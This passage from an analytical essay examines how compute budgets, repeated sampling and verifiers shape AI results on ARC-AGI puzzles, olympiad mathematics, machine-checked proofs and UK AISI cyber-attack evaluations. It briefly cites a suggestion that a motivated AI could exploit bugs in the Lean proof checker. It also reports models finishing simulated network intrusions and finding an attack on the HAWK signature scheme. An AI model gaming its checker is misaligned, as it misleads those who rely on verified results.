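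The gain belongs to the model when it finds its own mistakes, as Gemini did, but if the evaluator supplies the tests, the gain carries over only to uses with equally good tests. An evaluator can separate the model's contribution from the verifier's by using the same samples to report scores for a single try, for the system's own selection and for a perfect verifier's selection.

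## OpenAI's o3 on the ARC-AGI puzzles

An ARC-AGI puzzle comes with a partial verifier, because a solver can test any proposed rule on the puzzle's examples. Each example shows a grid of colored squares before and after some change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Suppose one blue square in the top row becomes a full blue row in the first example, and one red square in the middle row becomes a full red row in the second. If the new grid has one green square in the bottom row, the right answer is a full green bottom row.

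Every square of the answer has to be right. Even a three-by-three grid can be filled in a billion ways with the puzzles' ten colors, so random guessing almost never works. People find the puzzles easy. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report, describes two people who scored 97% and 98% on the original private set and together solved every puzzle in it.

### Intelligence as efficiency

The software engineer François Chollet published the puzzles in 2019, along with a paper on what he wanted them to measure. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, since unlimited built-in knowledge or practice can produce great skill in a system that can do nothing else. He defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. In simplified form, his formula is:

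intelligence = average over tasks of [generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)]

Generalization difficulty is how much a task differs from what the system has encountered before. Priors are the relevant knowledge the system starts with, and experience is the information it takes in while learning. If two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same level of skill, but one needs 10 examples and the other needs 10,000, the first is more intelligent. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, accepts that this efficiency is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all there is to intelligence.

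The formula leaves out the computation a system uses while answering. Chollet mentions computation, time and energy only as other kinds of efficiency that one could add. Under the 2019 definition, training on similar puzzles counts against a system, but making a thousand tries at a puzzle does not. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that Chollet co-founded to run the tests, has since moved toward counting cost. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* page plots scores against cost per task and treats solving problems with few resources as part of intelligence.

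### Thousands of programs from GPT-4o

In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o could solve only about 5% of the puzzles by itself. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raised this to 50% on the public test puzzles with the method he describes in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*. He had the model write about 8,000 Python programs per puzzle, each an attempt at the rule, and revise some of them. He chose among the programs by running them on the puzzle's examples. ARC Prize reports that he scored 43% on unpublished puzzles with 2,048 programs per puzzle. Its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists the cost of that run as $40,000, or about $400 per puzzle if the run covered the usual 100.

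The selection used only the examples that every solver gets, so Greenblatt needed no oracle feedback. A program can still be a false positive, fitting all the examples but failing on the new grid. It is harder to say how much of the score belongs to GPT-4o, because Greenblatt had studied the puzzles and devised the strategy himself. According to ARC Prize, blind search programs that enumerated possible rules, with no language model, had reached up to 50% on this test years earlier. They presumably tried far more rules per puzzle than GPT-4o did, but the score alone could not show that GPT-4o was any better.

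### The o3 preview at two budgets

In December 2024, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reported results for a preview of o3, the reasoning model that later did well on olympiad programming problems. At OpenAI's direction, ARC Prize tested it with both 6 and 1,024 samples per puzzle.

| Puzzles | Samples per puzzle | Score | Tokens per puzzle | Estimated cost per puzzle |
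|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 unpublished | 6 | 75.7% | 335,000 | $26 |
| 100 unpublished | 1,024 | 87.5% | 57 million | $4,560 |
| 400 public | 6 | 82.8% | 278,000 | $167 |
| 400 public | 1,024 | 91.5% | 24 million | $1,900 |

ARC Prize says the larger budget used about 172 times as much compute. On the unpublished puzzles, an average sample was about 56,000 tokens long at both budgets, so the extra money paid for more attempts rather than longer ones. The larger budget roughly halved the number of unsolved puzzles. It cost about $453,000 more, or $38,000 for each additional puzzle solved, while ARC Prize could pay a person about $5 per puzzle.

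The costs are estimates because OpenAI never sold the preview, and ARC Prize has since revised them twice. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, recorded the original estimate for the public puzzles with six samples as $6,677 in total, or about $17 per puzzle. In March 2025 ARC Prize switched to o1-pro's prices, which made the estimate ten times as high. In December 2025 it switched to o3-pro's price of $80 per million tokens. The $167 in the table seems to be left over from the March prices, and would be about $22 at the December price. At the March prices, the most expensive run would have cost about $34,000 per puzzle. All these figures are based on what OpenAI charged for similar models, which may be far from what the computation cost to run.

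The expensive run can be read as brute force that revealed little about ability. It took about 170 times as many attempts to solve half of the remaining puzzles. OpenAI had also trained the preview on 75% of the public training puzzles, which counts as experience in Chollet's formula. Cheap methods were already close to beating the test, since a large ensemble of low-budget competition programs could score 81% on a separate private set.

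Chollet, who wrote the announcement, instead called the result a breakthrough in adapting to new tasks. He argued that nobody could have achieved it by spending more on GPT-4, and he expected the cost to fall quickly over the following months and years.

The cheaper run supports him. With six samples, the preview scored 75.7% for $26 per puzzle, while GPT-4o had scored 43% with 2,048 programs for about $400. Enumeration had never passed 50%, so brute force plausibly explains only the last 12 points. But o3 could still have searched extensively within a single attempt of 56,000 tokens. Chollet guessed that it searched through possible lines of reasoning while another model judged them, but he had no information about how it worked. ARC Prize also does not say how the system chose its final answers from the samples, so we cannot separate the effect of sampling from that of selection as we could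 for o1-ioi.

### How the price fell

At first, ordinary users could not get the preview's scores. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the version of o3 OpenAI released in April 2025 scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. This model was different from the preview and had less compute available, and OpenAI had not trained it directly on the puzzles. At high effort it returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles, so ARC Prize left that score off its leaderboard.

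Later models matched the preview's best score at far lower cost. Willison quotes ARC Prize's announcement of a result for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025, and ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* reports one for a small Chinese model in July 2026.

| Date | System | Score on ARC-AGI-1 | Cost per puzzle | Cost compared with $4,560 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3 preview, 1,024 samples | 87.5% | $4,560 | – |
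| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $11.64 | about 390 times lower |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | 89.0% | $0.02 | about 228,000 times lower |

If costs fell roughly fourfold a year, as Ord estimates, they would have dropped only ninefold by July 2026. But starting from $4,560 exaggerates the decline, because most of that money went on the last 12 points. Measured from the $26 run, which scored lower than DeepSeek's model, the cost fell by a factor of about 1,300.

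Cheaper tokens cannot explain the whole drop. If DeepSeek's model had used 57 million tokens per puzzle, as the preview did, its cost of two cents per puzzle would imply a price of a thirtieth of a cent per million tokens. No developer charges close to that little, so the model must have used far fewer tokens. As with Deep Blue and later chess programs, much of the original computation made up for skill that the system lacked. For the six-sample run, the same calculation gives about six cents per million tokens, which is much closer to the prices of the cheapest models, so lower prices may account for most of the 1,300-fold drop.

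Some of the computation may have been unnecessary. ARC Prize (2025) describes a puzzle that Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved with 96 reasoning tokens, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, used 138,000.

These results fit the view that the expensive score was early evidence of an ability that soon became cheap to use. They do not show that the later models learned to reliably solve the puzzles that the preview solved in only a few of its attempts. Showing that would require comparing success rates puzzle by puzzle. ARC Prize published the preview's attempts on the public puzzles, but developers have been able to train on those puzzles ever since.

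### Harder puzzles in the same format

ARC Prize also worried that models were learning the test. It had not told Gemini 3 Deep Think which number stood for which color, or even that the puzzles came from ARC, yet the model used the right colors in its reasoning. ARC Prize concluded that the model's training data must have included many ARC puzzles. It believes this is helping models with both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, though it cannot tell how much, or whether developers intended it. A model that has learned only the style of the puzzles should struggle when that style changes.

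The successor, ARC-AGI-2, kept the format but made the rules harder. At least two untrained people solved each puzzle. The released o3 scored below 3% at both low and medium effort, for $1.22 to $2.52 per puzzle, so its skill on the older set barely carried over.

On the new set, as on the old one, a high score was expensive at first and was later matched cheaply. By December 2025, the company Poetiq had built a system that made Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly check and revise its answers, which raised its score from 31% at $0.81 per puzzle to 54% at about $31. Less than eight months later, DeepSeek's model scored 61.4% without Poetiq's system, at $0.04 per puzzle, almost 800 times less.

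Search without a neural network remained far behind. Case and Danger report in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* that their program for finding rules scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, at a cost of only $0.000035 per puzzle. They had built in pattern detectors to guide the search, so the score overstates what blind search can do.

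Program search with a language model did much better once the model improved. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that write and test programs for each puzzle, much as GPT-4o did for Greenblatt, with a further step that inspects and revises their answers. The system scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 using four modest graphics chips and a limit of twelve hours for the whole test. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner of the same competition reached 91.25% on the private puzzles, up from a winning score of 24% a year earlier.

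### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, changed the format to simple games. The system isn't told the rules or the goal, so it has to explore, guess what counts as winning, and plan. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 both scored below 1%.

The top scores on the same test were soon nearly perfect. The table combines the highest scores in ARC Prize's *Results*, as of November 2026, with 2026 results for which ARC Prize gives a cost. The last result comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

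| Puzzle set | Highest score | A 2026 score and its cost |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 98.5% (GPT-6.2 and several others) | 89.0% at $0.02 per puzzle (DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 95.8% (GPT-6.2) | 61.4% at $0.04 per puzzle (DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 100% (GPT-6.2) | 99.9% for about $19,000 in total (GPT-6 Astra) |

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend heavily on the harness, the software that passes information to the model and carries out its moves. ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. A second harness preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes a threefold improvement in GPT-5.6's scores to those two changes. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, at a cost of $26,000, and 99.9% with the second.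 The second harness gives the model access to its own earlier work but no answers, so the higher score seems the better measure of what the model can do. The standard harness is still useful for comparing models from different companies under the same conditions.

Success on the older puzzles was a poor guide to success on the games. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines's Inkling 2 Small both scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and were only about two points apart on ARC-AGI-2. On the ARC-AGI-3 games, Sonnet scored 72.44% and Inkling 2.55%. Different harnesses may account for some of this gap, but probably not most of it. An evaluator who had seen only the older scores would have thought the two models about equally good at handling new problems. Similarly, the o3 preview's expensive score was a sign that models would later solve ARC-AGI-1 cheaply, but it gave little information about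 tasks of a different kind.

The games also bring the test closer to Chollet's 2019 definition, because each action a system takes is part of its experience of the game. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. With the standard harness, raising its reasoning effort from medium to maximum increased its score from 38.6% to 62.7% and lowered the total cost from about $48,000 to $26,000, because it finished the games in fewer moves. By contrast, the o3 preview needed 172 times the compute to gain 12 points.

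## Olympiad medals and new theorems in mathematics

As with any exam, the answer to an ARC-AGI puzzle is already known, so a correct answer matters only as a sign of how a system would do on other problems. An open problem in mathematics is different because the aim is a single correct proof, which is just as useful if the system that found it never solves anything else. Heavy sampling can therefore make an exam score misleading and still be a sensible way to look for a proof.

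### The gold medals of July 2025

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a contest for high school students. On each of two days, contestants have four and a half hours to solve three problems with pen and paper. They write proofs, which people grade. In 2025 a gold medal required 35 of 42 points, and 67 of the 630 contestants won one.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced that experimental language models had solved five of the six Olympiad problems, just enough for gold. *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* reproduces OpenAI's announcement, which attributes the result to general-purpose reinforcement learning and more computation at test time. Three former medalists graded each of the OpenAI model's proofs and had to agree on the score. According to the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, quoted in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025),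 the model read the official problems, worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, and had no tools or internet access.

Google disclosed a little more about its method. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* quotes the company's description, which says the model could explore and combine several possible solutions at once before answering. Google also gave it more thinking time, a set of good solutions to earlier problems, and general hints on approaching olympiad problems. The company said the model finished within the contest's time limit.

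Neither company said how much computation its model used. A time limit is little guide to this, since a company can run a thousand copies of a model for four and a half hours, while a student works alone. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, an essay by the mathematician Emily Riehl, quotes the olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, as saying that the organization "cannot validate the methods". He said this applied to the amount of computation, any human involvement, and whether anyone could reproduce the results.

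### The same team under different rules

The mathematician Terence Tao, a former olympiad gold medalist, responded in a thread on Mastodon. He argued that AI's capability can vary by "several orders of magnitude" depending on the resources a system gets and how people report its results, so it is a mistake to ask simply whether a task is within AI's ability.

He asked readers to imagine a national team of six students whose leader changes the rules. The students get days instead of hours. The leader rewrites the problems in a more convenient form, allows calculators and textbooks, lets the students share ideas, and steers them away from dead ends. Then the leader submits only the best of their solutions, or quietly withdraws the team if none is good enough. The students still write every solution, but a team that would normally miss a bronze medal might now win gold.

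The companies' statements rule out some of these changes and leave others open:

| Change to the rules | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| More time | No | No |
| Rewritten problems | No | No |
| Outside help | No tools or internet | Earlier solutions and general hints |
| Several attempts at once | Extra computation, no details | Yes, number unknown |
| Discarded attempts | Unknown | Unknown |

Companies that quietly withdraw failed entries can distort the public record even if every result they announce is honest. A model with a 70% chance of solving each of five problems solves all five in about 17% of exams. If ten companies each enter such a model and announce only successes, the public has an 84% chance of hearing about at least one gold medal and never hears about the failed entries.

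Riehl makes a similar complaint about best-of-n when the model grades its own solutions. She compares it to several students working separately and then agreeing on one answer to hand in, which would probably raise human scores too. This is a fair objection to equating the model with a single gold medalist, but a weaker one to the model's competence. No automatic checker exists for proofs in ordinary language, so the model has to recognize a good proof to pick out its best one. o1-ioi's gold-level programming score, by contrast, depended on the contest judge to check thousands of programs.

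### What five solved problems measured

An exam score also depends on which problems the exam includes. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. He gave ratings between 5 and 25 to the five problems that the models solved, and 50 to the sixth. AI systems had already solved harder problems than those five. Google's Deep Think had solved one rated 30 from a US contest, and AlphaProof, a specialized Google system that writes formal proofs, had solved one rated 40 at the 2024 olympiad. No language model found even the correct final answer to the sixth problem.

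Public models may also have been close. MathArena, a group that tests models on mathematics contests, had each model write 32 solutions to a problem and judge them against each other in a knockout tournament. It did this four times, for 128 solutions in all. Epoch AI reports that in this setting Google's public Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the problem rated 25 and earned substantial partial credit on two others, though Riehl writes that no public model produced a completely correct solution. MathArena's impression was that the tournament helped considerably. A professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, said he had obtained all five solutions from Gemini 2.5 Pro with extra software around it and no further training.

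Epoch AI concludes that the real advance was in reliability. The experimental models had one submission per problem and produced five proofs without a logical gap. This is good evidence of competence, since a user also wants the first answer to be right. But it is evidence about the whole system, run at an undisclosed compute budget. If each submission was the best of hundreds of drafts, a single draft could still have failed most of the time.

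Some companies used formal proofs instead. Riehl reports that the startup Harmonic solved five problems and ByteDance four in Lean, a language whose checker tests every step of a proof. Their systems needed the problems in a special form and took days, so they benefited from two of the changes on Tao's list. But anyone could confirm their proofs without trusting the companies or their graders.

### A theorem on the third day

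In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which had been open since 2008. The conjecture concerns whether quantum computers can answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer reads of the data than ordinary computers need. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) explains how a statement about polynomials settles the matter:

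1. After a quantum computer has read its input T times, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial in the input bits, with degree d of at most 2T and values between 0 and 1.
2. The conjecture is that if such a polynomial varies appreciably, flipping some single bit changes it by a noticeable amount on average. This amount, the bit's influence, can shrink only as a fixed power of d.
3. An ordinary computer can therefore keep reading the most influential remaining bit. After a number of reads that grows only as a fixed power of T, the polynomial is nearly constant for most inputs, and the computer can predict the quantum computer's answer.

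The proof shows that some bit has an influence of at least about 1/d⁶ when the polynomial's variance is fixed. PSI's research system, which ran several copies of an unreleased Anthropic model, completed a first proof on the third day of its run. Lean verified that proof, and the system later improved the result twice.

PSI does not report the cost. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) writes that he does not know how much the company's software contributed and how much the model did. Missing information of this kind would make an olympiad score hard to interpret, but it has no bearing on whether the conjecture is true.

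*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, reports an attack on HAWK, a digital signature method that was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found the attack while working with one researcher. The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding it, and the designers withdrew their proposal the next day. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 in computation.

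$100,000 looks like a low price for finding a flaw in a standard before governments and companies adopted it, but it would be an absurd amount to spend on ARC-AGI puzzles. At the estimated price of the o3 preview's most expensive run, it would have paid for about 22 puzzles, which people could solve for $5 each.

### Why failures do not weaken a proof

A proof is correct if every step follows, no matter how many attempts came before it. Failed attempts make an exam score less valuable because the score is meant to predict how the system would do on other problems, whereas a proof can be judged on its own. The proof checker Lean can also give accurate feedback during real research, so a system that relies on it keeps that advantage outside a test, unlike one that relies on a hidden answer key.

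This reasoning needs a reliable checker, since a long enough search would find any false proof that the checker accepts. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that Lean has had bugs that allowed proofs of 0 = 1. He thinks an AI that was motivated enough could almost certainly exploit its remaining weaknesses. But he observes that nobody has had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several results without one did not hold up.

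People also have to check that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem, because Lean will accept a valid proof of the wrong one. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, implies that the prime numbers up to n are spread out much as if placed at random, with an error never much larger than the square root of n. On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a 17.4-million-line Lean proof that he had produced with the company's models. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) reports that the Lean community and the maintainers of its mathematical library confirmed both the statement and the proof.

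Lucky guessing could not produce millions of lines of valid argument, so the proof is far above the blind-search baseline that undermined some scores on short-answer tests. It is unclear how often such a run succeeds, and Alpöge did not disclose the computing power used, which Grey Enlightenment considers central to judging what an individual could hope to achieve with AI.

### Predicting the next proof

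Failed runs matter a great deal for predicting what a system will do next. Suppose a company announces ten proofs without saying how many problems it tried. The chance that the system will solve a similar problem is roughly 83% if it tried twelve, but about 1% if it tried a thousand.

Readers also can't work out the cost per success if a company doesn't disclose its failures. Anthropic's figure for HAWK is the price of finding one attack. If a company spent $100,000 on each of ten such schemes and broke only one, its cost per success would be $1 million.

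Aaronson's account of his own conjecture shows how little outsiders know about what a company has tried. When OpenAI released a large batch of proofs in October 2026, he was surprised that it didn't include a proof of his conjecture. He assumed the company had tried it and wondered whether it was much harder than the problems in the batch. If OpenAI did fail, its failure was weak evidence about the limits of AI, because another system succeeded at around the same time. PSI told Aaronson about its proof several weeks before announcing it in November.

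OpenAI's success rates on the Erdős conjecture that its model disproved are more informative, but they come from a problem that the company already knew its models could solve. The success rate on unsolved problems is probably lower.

Famous problems named in advance give better evidence than a list of successes chosen afterwards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky on this point. Before November, one could reasonably suspect that AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis was harder to dismiss this way because people had for decades named it as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI.

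Success by more than one system is also informative. Three days after the Riemann proof, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. It means that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent, a certain function of an n-by-n table of numbers, grows faster than any fixed power of n. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that the two companies proved different lower bounds:

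- Anthropic: exp(Ω((log n)^(4/3)))
- OpenAI: exp(Ω((log n)^(5/4)))

The symbol Ω means "at least some constant times," so Anthropic's bound is stronger for large n. It is unlikely that two companies both reached the same theorem within a day of each other by a fluke. But we can't tell from this how many other problems they both failed to solve.

Olympiad results were a poor basis for predicting new theorems. In July 2025 the mathematician Daniel Litt, whom Willison quotes, wrote that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was "obviously not" clearly on the horizon. He noted that contestants spend an average of an hour and a half on a problem, while good research takes months or years. He added that these obstacles might soon be overcome, and the proof came 16 months later. According to Yudkowsky, a week before it appeared, forecasters still expected it in 2035. Litt was right that the medals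 did not show that models could do long research, but they also could not show how soon later models would be able to.

### When a solved problem is itself a proxy

In September 2026, days after OpenAI released a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, 25 Fields Medalists objected to treating open problems as a benchmark. In their declaration, which Tao (2026) published in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, they argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. A solution to a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians would discuss, simplify and eventually teach to students. Machine proofs produced in rapid succession could bypass that work and damage the field.

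On this view, open problems always served partly as tests of insight because people could not solve them without it, much as chess once seemed to measure deep thinking because deep thinkers played it well. The medalists have a strong example in the Riemann proof. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a version in ordinary language would run to about 60,000 pages, and that Alpöge himself suspects most of it is unnecessary. The proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture is a counterexample, because it builds on earlier mathematicians' ideas and four experts had written an exposition of it within days of the announcement.

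Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medalist, gives the strongest reply in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026), partly because he agrees that mathematics faces a crisis. He denies that understanding is the only proper goal. Some mathematicians want above all to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that, others do the reverse, and many fall somewhere between. He thinks the field has benefited from all of them, and he does not want to tell the problem solvers that their temperament is wrong.

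Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) adds two objections. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind points out that mathematicians routinely use theorems they have not fully understood, and some human proofs are already too long for any one person to absorb. M. Levent Doğan agrees that understanding matters most but notes that universities have long rewarded people for the number of papers they publish.

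These replies make a good case that a proof nobody understands can still be worth having, but they do not show that a system that finds one understands mathematics as a person does. Gowers has particular reason to see the difference. His group at Cambridge had been trying to make computers prove interesting theorems by studying how people find proofs. Language models now prove such theorems without the group's insights, which removes one of its main motives, but he still thinks the human process is worth understanding.

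## Cyber tests by the UK AI Security Institute at rising budgets

In computer security, as in formal mathematics, success is easy to recognize. An attack that gets into a system has worked, however many attempts failed before it. A larger budget might therefore make a weak attacker dangerous, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the effect of budget size.

AISI mainly uses two types of test. One is a set of short security puzzles, in which a model must exploit a weakness to reach a hidden piece of text called a flag. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* sorts these puzzles into four levels. The easiest suit someone with technical training but little security knowledge, such as a data analyst, and the hardest call for ten or more years of experience. Flags are normally so long that blind guessing would score practically zero.

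The other test is The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 computers. The model starts with access to one part of the network and has to complete a chain of 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

Both tests are easier than a real attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* notes that its simulated networks have no active defenders and that models face no penalty for setting off alarms. A failed attempt uses only computation, whereas on a defended network it might end the attack.

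### What the extra tokens bought

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports a March 2026 study with Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns (steps by the model). A model can only read a limited amount of text at once, so AISI's software condensed the earlier parts of each attempt.

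Models solved about 8% of AISI's puzzles only after the token limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. An average run at the higher limit cost about $10, and no run cost more than $60. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points, and newer models gained more than older ones. AISI cautions that it ran too few attempts to estimate the success rates precisely.

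The network exercise took even more computation. According to AISI, no model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on this exercise and on a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of leveling off. The increase required no special skill from the person running the model. Newer models also got further on the same budget, with the average at 10 million tokens rising from 1.7 steps to 9.8 over 18 months of model releases. The best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps.

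In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the exercise. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, each with up to 100 million tokens, and completed 22 steps on average. That average matched the best run among the earlier models, much as o3 with 50 submissions came close to o1-ioi's score with 10,000. In both cases, the match could be a coincidence. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts.

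### Long work compared with blind search

The typing monkey's score also rises with the logarithm of its budget, but each extra letter in its task multiplies the number of tries it needs by 26.

AISI found a much gentler increase in token use when it compared the time a skilled person needs for a task with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve it. The comparison covered 78 of AISI's puzzles and 211 software tasks from METR. Token use grew roughly in proportion to human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long took an agent about 5 to 10 times as many tokens. Token use grows this way when a system works through a task step by step.

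The exact rate is uncertain. AISI's rough examples imply a steeper rise: thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long one. The data also leave out tasks that no agent solved, some of which may need far more tokens. But even the steeper rate is far below the monkey's.

This suggests that each larger budget lets the models finish another group of longer tasks, which explains the rising scores better than luck does.

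The network exercise is the clearest example. A budget of 100 million tokens allows one run of that length or ten runs of 10 million. Mythos Preview finished the exercise in 3 of its 10 long runs. Ten runs of 10 million tokens would probably all have failed, since no model had finished with less than 30 million.

### The length of task a model can finish

AISI also uses its puzzle results to estimate a model's 80% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model would complete 80% of the time. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the puzzles and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It then fitted a curve of how a model's success rate falls as the puzzles get longer. With 2.5 million tokens per puzzle, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

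For the best recent models, AISI estimates that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens extends the horizon from about 2 hours to 14. AI also seems to improve faster when tested with the larger budget. For models from the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper, so a horizon that doubles every four months on the small budget would double every two and a half months on the large one.

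The figure of 14 hours is a rough extrapolation. In May 2026, AISI reported that its longest puzzle would take a person 12 hours and that only six puzzles would take eight hours or more. It also said that without the 2.5-million-token limit, success rates were too high to calculate a horizon. The fitted curve can be misleading even with that limit. Mythos Preview solved all six long puzzles every time within it, which is hard to reconcile with a horizon of about two hours for frontier models. The evidence that larger budgets help is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular number of hours.

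### Seven tests with one method

Hacking may be unusually well suited to long attempts, because a model can see whether each action worked. McFadyen and colleagues therefore also ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five tests of mathematics, software, medicine and expert knowledge. They added AISI's existing results for the puzzles and the network exercise, for a total of seven tests.

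On the five new tests, each model attempted every task in five independent runs under each of two conditions. With oracle feedback, the model was told whether each answer it submitted was correct, while without feedback it saw only a confirmation that the software had saved its answer. Either way, the model could submit up to 999 answers per run, but a run ended early if it kept submitting nearly the same answer. The existing cyber results came only from runs with oracle feedback.

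The table shows how much the average score rose, in percentage points, between the largest budget that earlier evaluations usually allowed and the limit in this study.

| Test | Tasks used | Usual budget (tokens) | Limit in this study | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
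| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (problems in real software) | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath result is uncertain because it rests on only 12 problems. Each problem is worth 8.3 points, so the average gain is between one and two problems.

The two smallest gains, on SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, followed very different budget increases. The SWE-Bench Pro budget less than doubled, so the result is little evidence of what a much larger budget could do. The HealthBench budget grew about 600-fold, and the score still hardly rose. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and helps little when feedback is weak or absent.

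AISI's blog post about this research reports a gain of about 25% on the two software tests, which seems to contradict the table. But its figure covers the increase from 1 million to 10 million tokens, while the table starts at 7.3 million for TerminalBench and 16 million for SWE-Bench Pro, after most of the improvement has already happened.

Either starting point is defensible. Earlier evaluations of TerminalBench limited the time for each task, and McFadyen and colleagues converted these limits into tokens. The longest limit, 3.3 hours, gives the figure of 7.3 million tokens. The median limit was only 15 minutes, so the usual budget for most tasks was probably much closer to 1 million.

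### Reach, reliability and efficiency

A higher score at a large budget can mean that a model solves new tasks, or that it solves the same tasks more often. McFadyen and colleagues separate these possibilities with three measures:

- Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two independent runs.
- Reliability is the share of runs that succeed on the tasks within a model's reach.
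- Efficiency is the number of tokens a model needs to solve those tasks.

Reach requires two successes in five runs to exclude lucky successes. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a task in one run, it has a 23% chance of at least one success in five runs but only a 2% chance of two or more. If its chance per run is 50%, the figures are 97% and 81%. The rule removes most flukes and keeps most tasks that the model can solve fairly often. It would also usually exclude a task that the model solves once in 20 runs, even though the model would almost certainly solve it at least once in 100 runs.

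The next table gives the estimated change from the oldest model to the newest on each test, for tasks of average difficulty. McFadyen and colleagues left out the network exercise because it is a single task.

| Test | Reach | Reliability | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's security puzzles | +49 points | +22 points | −75% |
| FrontierMath | +63 points | +60 points | No clear change |
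| TerminalBench | +25 points | +15 points | −33% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 points | +22 points | No clear change |
| HealthBench | +10 points | No clear change | −49% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 points | +10 points | −19% |

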